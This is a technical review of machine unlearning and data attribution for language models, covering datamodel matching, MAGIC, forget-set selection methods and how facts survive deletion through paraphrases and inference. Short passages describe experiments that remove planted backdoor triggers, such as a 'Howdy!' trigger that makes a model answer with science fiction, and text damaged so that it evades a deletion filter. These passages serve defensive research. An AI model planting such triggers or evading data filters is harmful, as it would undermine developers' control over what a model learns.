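A datamodel is a regression fitted to the results of many training runs. To build one for Marie Curie's birthplace, a developer would draw a random half of the training documents, train a model on it from scratch, and record how strongly the model favours "Warsaw". After thousands of repetitions with different halves, the developer fits a linear function that predicts the recorded value from the list of documents present:

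output ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ, with the sum taken over the documents in the subset.

The weight βᵢ estimates how much document i adds to the output.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. They recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They assumed that a prediction depends on only some of the training examples, so their regression also penalised large weights, which sets many of them to zero. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier took about 17 seconds to train on one GPU, and they used the same classifiers for every image they wanted to explain.

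For new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true average margins. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the datamodels was enough to make retrained classifiers misclassify the image.

A linear function can't represent documents that substitute for one another. Suppose that documents A and B both give Curie's birthplace, and that a model learns the fact if it trains on at least one of them. If we score the model 1 when it knows the fact and 0 when it doesn't, a least-squares fit to all four subsets of the two documents predicts a score of 0.25 plus 0.5 for each document present.

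| Documents present | True output | Datamodel prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing A alone has no true effect, and neither does removing B alone, yet the datamodel predicts a drop of 0.5 for each.

### Datamodel matching

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) uses datamodels to predict the output a retrained model would give for each example. These predictions provide a target for unlearning, which gradient ascent lacks. In the paper's experiments, SCRUB, a strong earlier unlearning method, reached the target at different times for different images and then overshot it on many of them.

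The starting point is a hypothetical procedure called oracle matching, in which the developer can see the outputs of a retrained model, the "oracle", but not its weights. The developer combines the forget set with a random sample of the retain set and fine-tunes the existing model on this data to minimise the squared difference between its output scores and the oracle's.

The examples used for matching the oracle have to include the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues showed this with a linear regression that had 400 weights and 100 training examples, five of them in the forget set. Matching the oracle on the retained examples alone achieved almost no unlearning, because nearly all of the necessary weight change was in directions that don't affect predictions on those examples.

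A real developer has no oracle, so a second procedure, datamodel direct (DM-Direct), predicts its outputs. It takes the existing model's output f(x) for an input x and subtracts the weights of the forgotten examples in the datamodel for x:

h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), with the sum taken over the forget set.

A developer could use these corrected outputs without changing the model, but every new input would need its own datamodel, and the developer would still be running the original model. Datamodel matching (DMM) therefore computes h(x) for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the model towards those values. A retain sample of about 4% of the training data was enough, which limits the number of datamodels needed.

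For documents A and B, DMM starts from the model's actual output of 1 instead of the datamodel's prediction of 1.25. Removing both documents gives h = 0, which is correct. Removing only A gives h = 0.5, so DMM would train the model to half-forget a fact that retraining would leave intact.

With many documents, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose any one of forty documents is enough to teach the fact. A random half of the corpus almost always contains at least one of them, so any particular document hardly ever matters, and its weight is 0.5³⁹, practically zero. DM-Direct then predicts that the model will still know the fact after all forty are deleted.

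Fitting the datamodel on smaller subsets gives each document more weight, but the predicted output depends heavily on the subset size. With subsets of 10%, each weight is 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, and the predicted output after removing all forty documents is 0.34. With subsets of 5%, the predicted output is −4.4. Ilyas and colleagues found that the most useful subset size varies with the setting. No single size could suit every fact in a web corpus, where one fact has two supporting documents and another has thousands.

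### How close DMM comes to retraining

To measure success, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. They train 100 models without the forget set and apply the unlearning method to 100 models trained on everything. For each image, they sort the 100 margins from each group into a histogram with 20 bins. If P(b) is the share of retrained models in bin b and Q(b) is the share of unlearned models, then

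KLoM = Σ P(b) · log[P(b) / Q(b)].

Identical histograms score zero. A bin that is empty in only one histogram counts as 0.00001 there, which limits the score to about 12. KLoM penalises both too little forgetting and too much. In an earlier test, U-LiRA, an attacker guesses whether a model has unlearned an example or never saw it. A ruined model that gives the same output for everything passes U-LiRA, because the attacker can do no better than chance, but it gets a bad KLoM score.

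The experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. Some of the twelve forget sets were random and others contained similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. The baselines were gradient ascent on the forget set, further training on the retain set, and SCRUB, which combines the two. DMM had better KLoM scores than all three for the same amount of fine-tuning, and came close to full retraining. The baselines often scored worse than the original model with no unlearning.

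Oracle matching needed less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and DMM performed about as well. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do equally well on the forget set.

DMM also preserved accuracy. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 11%, about chance level, on one CIFAR-10 forget set, and SCRUB reduced it to 82% on two others. DMM's accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% on all nine forget sets. The retrained models scored 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points lower than DMM, so DMM doesn't match retraining exactly. The largest mismatches in KLoM were on some of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses part of the original overfitting on these images.

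One of their ablations kept only each image's effect on its own prediction and ignored its effect on other images. This made no difference for random forget sets but gave worse results on groups of similar images. Documents that state the same fact are similar in this sense, so a version for language would also need the effects between documents. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), which also compares 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, suggests that statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets may be a central reason why gradient ascent fails. A removal list for a fact will usually create such dependence, because other documents about the same person remain.

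The 5% figure excludes the compute needed to build the datamodels. The main results used 20,000 models, each trained on half of the data, which is equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs. If each deletion request then saves 95% of a run, the method uses less compute overall than retraining only after about 10,500 requests. Unlearning was still effective with only 1,000 models, which lowers that number to about 530. But Georgiev and colleagues warn that after too many updates the model may differ so much from the original that the datamodels need recalculating.

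Replacing the regression with TRAK cut the computation needed for attribution about a thousandfold. Unlearning worked less well than with fitted datamodels, but still much better than with the earlier methods.

### MAGIC and cheaper predictions

A developer can also obtain the weights of a linear datamodel by differentiating through a single training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the model's starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model. Each training example gets an importance weight wᵢ, which is 1 when the example is fully present and 0 when it is absent. The final output is then a function f(w) of these importance weights.

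MAGIC works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it uses the chain rule to calculate how much each wᵢ affected the output through that step, then adds up the contributions. The prediction for removing a set S is

f(without S) ≈ f(full data) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, with the sum taken over S.

This is the influence function without an approximate Hessian and without the assumption that training reached a minimum.

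To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and true losses, known as the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA. TRAK and EK-FAC reached about 0.25 at best on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's score fell when they removed more data, because its formula is a linear approximation around the full dataset.

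We can learn little about redundant documents from these scores. Like other additive methods, MAGIC can score both A and B near zero when the model has learned Curie's birthplace firmly from both, and it would then wrongly predict that removing both has no effect. The LDS test would rarely detect this mistake, because a random 1% deletion removes both documents only about once in 10,000 draws.

In practice, MAGIC also requires that small changes to the importance weights not change the derivatives abruptly. Many standard training procedures fail this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix the problem, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

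Explaining one output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single image, this is much less than TRAK or EK-FAC requires, but the compute grows in proportion to the number of outputs, and DMM needs a prediction for every example it fine-tunes on.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) score many questions with fewer backward passes than there are questions. One backward pass can differentiate a weighted mixture of many outputs as easily as a single output. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of mixtures and estimates each question's scores from the part of those scores that the mixtures capture. They tested it on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. For 500 questions, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.39 with 50 mixtures and 0.55 with 100, while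 a separate pass for each question reached 0.995.

DMM may still work despite this large loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, better datamodels improved unlearning only up to a point, and even TRAK's rough predictions were useful. Neither MAGIC nor SPELL has been tested for unlearning, though Ilyas and Engstrom name it as a possible application.

### Obstacles to using DMM on a pretrained language model

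Georgiev, Park and colleagues introduce DMM in a blog post with the example of a language model that must unlearn the text of Harry Potter, but they test it only on image classifiers. The closest published method for language models is DareU, which trains a model to lower its attribution scores. DareU doesn't predict what a retrained model would output, so it has no equivalent of h(x).

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the number of outputs is one obstacle. A CIFAR-10 classifier produces ten scores per image. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary produces 50,000 scores at every position, or about 26 million for a 512-token passage. A developer could predict only the score for "Warsaw" and hold all other outputs at their present values. This would take far less computation, but it would miss any other changes that retraining would cause.

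The compute needed for training is just as prohibitive. Fitting datamodels with 1,000 models trained on half the corpus would take as much compute as 500 pretraining runs, or $50 billion at the $100 million quoted for GPT-4. MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five runs per pass, so 50 mixtures would still take the equivalent of 150 to 250 runs. Checking the result with KLoM would then require 100 retrained models, and a good score would show only that the outputs match. The weights could still store the fact.

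Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start, because MAGIC's predictions are already accurate there and each run is short. Researchers could plant invented facts in one, two, five or forty documents, delete some or all of the documents for each fact, and compare DMM's targets with the outputs of retrained models. The forty-document facts would be the hardest test, because both fitted datamodels and MAGIC could predict no change when all forty documents are removed.

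## Choosing the forget set when only the unwanted knowledge is known

Influence updates and datamodel matching both start from a forget set, and most unlearning benchmarks supply one. TOFU gives every method the exact questions and answers to forget. Real requests rarely include a forget set. Someone may want a model to stop giving out their address, or a music publisher may want it to stop reproducing a song, without knowing which training documents are responsible. The developer has to turn the request into a set of examples before running any unlearning algorithm.

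*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) calls this step forget set curation and introduces a benchmark for it, CleanSlate. The benchmark concerns removing verbatim text rather than facts. The aim is a model that can no longer continue a song's lyrics word for word but can still answer questions about them, so the results apply only loosely to removing facts.

### How far a song spreads through a corpus

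CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Jha and colleagues measured each work's corpus footprint by exact matching. For a given n, a word in the lyrics counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least n words that also occurs in the corpus.

In a collection of mid-training data for the OLMo 3 models, matching runs of five or more words covered 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and runs of 25 or more covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these included a Python file on GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* story about a flash mob, and a food review that worked the chorus into a passage about a sandwich. A developer who searched only for copies of the lyrics would miss all three.

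Part of a footprint can be older than the work. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of its lyrics matched runs of seven or more words in a corpus collected before the song's release. A model can also predict lyrics that have no footprint. Llama-3.1-8B gives a high probability to parts of another Weeknd song, "Drive", which came out after the model's training and so can't be found in its training data. The chorus is so repetitive that the prompt already contains most of the answer.

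Exact matching is a rough measure. A change in spacing or capitals breaks a match, while a run of five common words can match by coincidence. A match also does not prove that the text influenced the model, although the passages that models reproduce most readily, such as choruses, also tend to occur most often in the corpus.

### Forget sets built by search

Jha and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They slid a window along each work, using 100 characters as the prompt and the next 100 as the text to reproduce. A window was extractable if the model gave the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. For each model, they requested the removal of 50 works with many extractable windows (38 for OLMo-3-7B, which had fewer such works). The model was supposed to keep all the other works.

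They built three forget sets by search. Two came from BM25 searches, one of part of OLMo 3's pretraining data and one of its mid-training data. The third came from exact matches in the mid-training data. A fourth, "evaluation-aware" set consisted of the test windows themselves, which is an unrealistic way to choose examples but shows what happens when no search is needed. They then ran SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimisation, on each set.

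With BM25 search over the pretraining data, the number of extractable windows fell by an average of 21.4% in the requested works and 23.4% in the works meant to be kept. The other two searches gave similar results. The results varied widely between models. OLMo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the windows in the requested works and 30.8% of those in the works meant to be kept, OLMo-3-7B hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% of the requested windows but 51.2% of the others.

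The evaluation-aware set removed 99.4% of the requested windows, along with 86.3% of the windows in other works. Average scores on six general tests fell by 5.5 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points on BBH, a test of reasoning. Some models also lost knowledge about the works. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about their content fell from 34.7% to 12.8%.

Search and the evaluation-aware set are hard to compare fairly because the sets differ greatly in size. For OLMo-3-32B, BM25 search over the pretraining data produced 2,737 windows, while the evaluation-aware set had 67,323. SimNPO made one pass over each set, so the larger one caused about 25 times as many weight updates. The searched corpora are also training data for only the two OLMo models. The other four models learned the songs from collections that Jha and colleagues did not search.

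The choice of unlearning algorithm changed the results even more. Jha and colleagues tested two other methods on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains the model to match a copy of its own predictions in which the score of each unwanted token is lowered. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget text towards a random direction. The table gives averages for three models.

| Forget set | Algorithm | Drop in requested works | Drop in other works | Change on general tests, points |
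|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining data | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL removed nearly everything with the BM25 sets, so the search had evidently found enough text. (UNDIAL and RMU made two passes over the data, which may explain some of their advantage over SimNPO.) But no combination was selective. Jha and colleagues attribute this to overlapping footprints, since one song's documents also support many others. The retain set may also be a cause, because it consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages in every run, so nothing in training rewarded the model for still completing other songs.

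### Small forget sets can be enough

UNDIAL's finding with incomplete search results agrees with earlier evidence that an unlearning algorithm doesn't need every relevant document. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, applied RMU to a 7-billion-weight model with the forget set for WMDP's biosecurity questions. The full set lowered accuracy on these questions from 64.7% to 30.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A random 5% of the set lowered accuracy to 28.0%, averaged over five draws, and the model's MMLU score was within a point of what it was with the full set.

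A coreset is a subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. Small coresets needed more passes over the data, with a 1% sample taking over 70 compared with RMU's usual one. Three methods more elaborate than random selection gave little or no improvement over it. The effect also appeared with NPO and on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning the Harry Potter books and a set of news articles.

Deletion and retraining lacks this tolerance for missing examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested models trained on data of which 1% had been manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining still left the damage in place. One unlearning algorithm removed the effect of a planted trigger when given only 10% of the manipulated examples, but it failed on the other type of manipulation and made the model less accurate overall. When a developer retrains, the model learns again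 from any manipulated examples they missed, whereas updating the finished weights can also remove the influence of examples similar to those provided.

This spreading may also explain why small forget sets seem to work so well. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the keywords in a small forget set and ran RMU on the keywords alone. This achieved most of the unlearning, and the unlearned model responded to biosecurity text with strings of nonsense. The update seems to make the model fail whenever certain words appear, which takes few examples to teach. They also suspect that the documents in these benchmarks are so similar that any few of them represent the rest, and expect a weaker effect with more varied data. In some tests, models unlearned on small sets recovered the knowledge faster when later fine-tuned on unrelated data.

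The same spreading can damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that forget sets cause more damage when the model's internal representations of their examples vary more. The researchers took the 10% of examples that stood out most out of the forget set and unlearned the rest. The model also forgot the examples they had taken out, and it lost less of its other knowledge.

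### Choosing examples by gradient

Two studies start from a few unwanted outputs and use gradients to find the training examples to forget. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RASLIK, which compares the compressed gradient of each training example with that of an unwanted output. The examples with the most similar gradient directions form the forget set, and those with the most opposite directions form the retain set.

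Liu and colleagues tested RASLIK on a planted behaviour, in which the word "Howdy!" made OLMo-2-7B answer with science fiction. After gradient ascent with further training on the retain set, they used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was not science fiction. The average was 0.911 with RASLIK's forget sets, 0.874 with examples drawn from the true poisoned ones, 0.573 with BM25's sets and 0.040 with random sets. But when the task was to remove facts about a virtual world from the same model, random sets did about as well as RASLIK's. On a measure of how much of the target text the model still reproduced, RASLIK scored 0.176 and random selection 0.174.

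Ranking by similarity can fill a forget set with near-copies. *GRACE*, by Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), avoids this by choosing examples that complement each other. It averages the gradients of 10 or 20 known bad examples to get a forget direction, g_f, and shortlists the examples whose gradients are most similar to it. It then adds examples one at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of g_f that the earlier choices don't account for. If the shortlist contained ten copies of a biography of Marie Curie, GRACE would be unlikely to choose a second one.

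For the retain set, GRACE takes each remaining example's gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along the forget direction:

g⊥ = g − (g · g_f / ‖g_f‖²) g_f.

With g_f = (2, 0) and g = (3, 4), this leaves (0, 4). GRACE groups the examples by what is left and picks representatives from every group, so the retain set covers many subjects.

Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. They fine-tuned two models on each mixture and measured what share of the hidden examples each method recovered. The embedding method compares texts by meaning, as DPR does.

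| Method | Harry Potter, Llama-3.1-8B | Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-3B | Biosecurity, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 47.7% | 55.6% | 47.7% | 55.6% |
| RASLIK | 28.9% | 61.7% | 15.6% | 81.1% |
| GRACE | 46.7% | 82.2% | 43.3% | 87.8% |

These differences had almost no effect on forgetting. For each of four unlearning algorithms, the average forgetting scores of the three selection methods were within 0.012 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. All the scores were at least 0.95, which left little room for a better forget set to improve them. A model also scores well if it fails to reproduce the answer for any reason. Gradient ascent with retain training, for example, scored 0.99 or more on forgetting but as low as 0.105 on material the model should have kept.

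The choice of examples made more difference to the rest of the model's knowledge. GRACE preserved the most of it in six of eight combinations of model and algorithm, although the spread between runs was often larger than its lead. Both of its sets seem to contribute to this. In a test with SimNPO and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only GRACE's forget set with RASLIK's lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.57 to 0.55 on biosecurity and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter.

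### Forget sets chosen by attribution

If a small forget set is enough, it matters less that gradient methods miss many of the documents stating a common fact. A removal list with only half the documents on Curie's birthplace would probably fail, but the same list might work well as a forget set. The suitability of the chosen documents for unlearning matters more, and high attribution scores don't guarantee it.

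Yu and colleagues found that the documents that matter most to a retrained model are largely not the ones annotated as stating the fact. Deleting such a document removes whatever influence it had, but most unlearning algorithms instead make the model worse at predicting the document's own words. For example, gradient ascent on the passage about Gerlaw City, which ranked first for Disneyland's name, would mainly make the model forget who Gerlaw City is named after. A list that mixes such passages with direct statements would also be more varied, so, based on Patil and colleagues' findings, unlearning on it would probably do more damage.

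Related documents can still help if they support the fact itself. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares forget sets of 236 examples with and without supporting facts, from which the model could infer the target. Including them raised the forgetting score for all five algorithms tested, by 0.033 to 0.167, but also did some damage to nearby knowledge. An attribution method would therefore have to distinguish a passage that supports Curie's birth in Warsaw from one that only teaches the model how sentences about birthplaces end.

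A developer may not need the training documents to remove knowledge, though they remain essential for removing the influence of those documents. *Confess What You Know* (2026) writes question-and-answer pairs about TOFU's invented authors without using the training data, then discards those whose answers the model can't reliably reproduce. This reduced one set from 757 pairs to 300 and brought it closer overall to the 400 pairs the model had learned.

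No published study appears to have built a forget set by attribution over a pretraining corpus. RASLIK and GRACE searched fine-tuning collections of at most about 57,000 examples, and *GUARD* (2025) uses attribution only to weight the examples in an existing forget set. Jha and colleagues call influence-based selection from trillions of tokens an open challenge. On a smaller scale, TrackStar has already ranked the passages of C4 for thousands of facts. Researchers could compare three forget sets of equal size, made from TrackStar's top passages, BM25's top passages, and newly written statements of the fact, using the same unlearning algorithm and retain set for each. This would show whether tracing finds better examples than a search engine or a person writing the fact down.

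## How knowledge survives through paraphrases, near-copies and inference

Tracing rarely finds every document that states a common fact, and it misses more documents when more of them state the fact. Suppose 1,000 documents say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If tracing finds 95% of them, 50 stay in the training data, and if it finds 99%, 10 stay. For a fact with 10,000 documents, finding 99% still leaves 100. These rates are optimistic. Without the log-odds correction, the gradient methods that Yu and colleagues tested found at most about half of the documents when a fact had only fifty.

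A model may still learn the fact from ten leftover documents, depending on how many exposures (training steps on text that states the fact) it needs. The count also excludes documents that never state the fact but from which the model can infer it.

### How often a model has to see a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted 120 passages about invented people, places and governments. Each passage appeared once, ten times in identical wording, or ten times in different wordings, with repeats 100 training steps apart. After every step, they measured the log-probability of the missing words in test sentences.

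Each exposure raised the log-probability, which then fell until the next one. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Identical copies gave a larger boost than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were similar.

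From these curves Chang, Park and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures so long that the model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next. Incomplete deletion could therefore be enough to remove a fact if it widens the gap past this threshold. In a run of 500,000 steps, 1,000 evenly spaced documents give one exposure every 500 steps. Deleting 95% of them widens the gap to 10,000 steps, and deleting 99% widens it to 50,000. If the threshold lies between those two gaps, the fact disappears after the 99% deletion, even though the list missed 10 documents.

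But the threshold is an extrapolation from exposures 100 steps apart, and it probably differs between facts. It also depends on batch size. Cutting the batch size to a sixteenth made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter, so models trained with large batches can retain rarer facts. The 7-billion-weight model also gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-weight model. A deletion list that works on a small research model may therefore fail on a large one.

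Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tried to measure directly how much paraphrased text a model needs to learn facts. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens and inserted paraphrases of four of the same invented texts. Every 1,000 steps, a control algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers and adjusted the number of paraphrases to keep that probability on a rising target line. By the end it had inserted 26 million tokens, about 6.5 million per text, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. If a paraphrase has 300 tokens, that is more than 20,000 exposures per text.

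This estimate is not a minimum, because the algorithm was designed to suppress the knowledge early in training and the small model that wrote the paraphrases may have produced uninformative text. In the fine-tuning benchmark of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, 200 repetitions of a single document taught most of the facts. These estimates are too far apart to establish how many documents can safely remain after deletion.

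### Why varied wording matters

Ten independent biographies left in the training data can teach a model more about a person than ten copies of one press release. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each covering six facts such as birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, according to a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023). With five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96.6% correctly.

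Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason in the models' activations. After training on varied biographies, a simple classifier could predict a person's facts from the activations at that person's name. After training on a single biography, the information was spread across the biography's words, so the model could retrieve it only by reciting the biography.

If a developer removes all but one document about Curie's birth, the fact will probably still be accessible, as two other results from the same experiments suggest. Varying the biographies of only some of the people, the "celebrities", also made the facts about everyone else much easier to retrieve. And when the training data included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, models that had seen one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Both results are relevant to models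 trained on web text, which contains many celebrities and many questions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on facts in few wordings can still learn to generalise if it uses the word representations of a model trained on many.

A model can also learn a fact only approximately. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on repetitions of one statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when approximately right answers counted as correct. A retraining check with strict scoring could miss this partial knowledge.

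### Texts that explain the same thing

Paraphrases repeat a document sentence by sentence, but most text about a subject doesn't. A research paper leads to blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers that cover the same material differently. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, called these "auxiliary views" and tested how much a model learns from them. They took 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training data ended, and had language models write paraphrases, blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about them. Every version of the training used the same number of tokens about the documents.

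The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the variant closest to real pretraining. The first column is the log-probability of the exact words missing from a sentence, where values nearer zero are better. The second column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts the document states, and the third gives accuracy on questions about facts it only implies.

| Text added to training | Exact words | Stated facts | Implied facts |
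|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that never saw the originals or their paraphrases did best on both sets of questions. Lee and colleagues didn't test removal, but the training data in the last row resembles what would remain if a developer deleted a document and every paraphrase of it but left the commentary. That model was worse at reproducing the exact words, so a test of wording would suggest that the deletion had worked.

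The auxiliary views also contained the target phrases less often than the originals, which would make them harder to find by text matching. The gains over the untrained model were modest, at most about ten points. The 1-billion-parameter model benefited little from auxiliary views, but their advantage grew with model size.

### Text that survives exact deletion

Verbatim text should be easier to delete than a fact, because a computer can search for it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by retraining models from scratch. They trained GPT-2-type models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents.

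They then slid a 50-token window over the whole corpus and deleted the window wherever it shared a run of n tokens with any of these sequences. Setting n = 50 removes only exact copies, while smaller values also remove partial matches. They trained a new model on the remaining text and repeated the test.

| Shortest run that triggers deletion | Training tokens kept | Sequences the new model still completed |
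|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Near-copies explain much of the first row. One surviving sequence was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The corpus also contained versions with a missing comma or "where in" for "wherein", and the model could reconstruct the standard text from these. Other surviving sequences were website templates that repeat on thousands of pages with only a name changed. Liu and colleagues searched for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-copies every time.

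The sequences that survived the stricter filters were mostly ones that anyone could continue, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. But one that survived the strictest filter was a numbered list of US presidents, which the new model continued with the correct dates for Jefferson and Madison. It presumably learned the dates from other pages and the format from other lists. The strictest filter also deleted nearly a third of the corpus, more than developers would give up for this purpose.

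These percentages don't apply to facts. Many of the surviving sequences are web templates, which makes survival look more common than it would be for ordinary prose. But the test also counts a single changed word as a failure, while a model can state Curie's birthplace in many ways. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment within their own training run, and their model completed 74.4% of the sequences it had never seen verbatim.

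### How little a near-copy needs to preserve

Liu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article and a company blog post, and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Even the smallest model learned to reproduce a text after training on versions in which random tokens replaced half of the original ones, because each version was missing a different half. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case, which changes how the software splits text into tokens, usually worked too, but cutting the text into short overlapping pieces mostly failed.

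This damage was designed to evade a filter, but bad scans, automatic transcripts and careless quotation damage ordinary text in similar ways. Several flawed copies can fill in each other's gaps, and a search for runs of matching words, like the one behind the CleanSlate footprints, could miss all of them. Larger models generally needed less intact text, which again suggests that a deletion tested on a small model may not work on a larger one.

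### Inference from scattered evidence

A model can also learn a fact that no remaining document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. In one task, a model fine-tuned on documents containing only indirect evidence about an unnamed city could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them.

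A biased coin shows why tracing and deletion work poorly on knowledge that a model infers from many records. Suppose the corpus records 1,000 flips, 700 of them heads. Deleting a random 95% leaves about 35 heads in 50 flips, and the bias is still visible. Each record matters so little that an accurate attribution score for it would be close to zero. To hide the bias, the developer would have to delete 400 heads and no tails, which would teach the model that the coin is fair.

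Facts that depend on a short chain are easier to remove. If the corpus gives Curie's birthplace only through Freta Street, deleting either link breaks the chain. The developer can choose the link that appears in fewer passages, here the passages about Curie, and keep those that locate the street. But every other chain leading to the fact has to be broken separately, and nobody has a list of them. In the OLMo 2 replays, only the broadest removal suppressed the facts completely, which suggests that the search for these chains might have to be extensive.

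It is hard to say how often this happens in pretraining. *Connecting the Dots* used fine-tuning data built around the hidden fact, without the unrelated text that surrounds such hints on the web. In the experiments of Chang, Park and colleagues, an exposure improved recall of a single sentence more than it improved answers that combined several sentences, but the model usually forgot the combined answers more slowly. The table from Lee and colleagues is more concerning because the original documents barely improved scores on questions about implied facts, while explanatory texts raised them by almost ten points.

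### Good guesses

A model can answer some questions correctly without any evidence about the particular subject. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, so many of the companies are in New York that a model that always gave the most common answer would do well on the city where a person works. The employer also determines the city, so a developer who deleted every sentence saying that someone works in Menlo Park, but left the one saying that she works at Meta, would have removed very little of the information about where she works.

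The first row of Lee and colleagues' results shows that before the model had seen anything about the 36 realistic documents, it correctly answered 34.3% of the questions about stated facts and 41.3% of those about implied ones. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice, and the rest presumably came from general knowledge of law, medicine and computer science.

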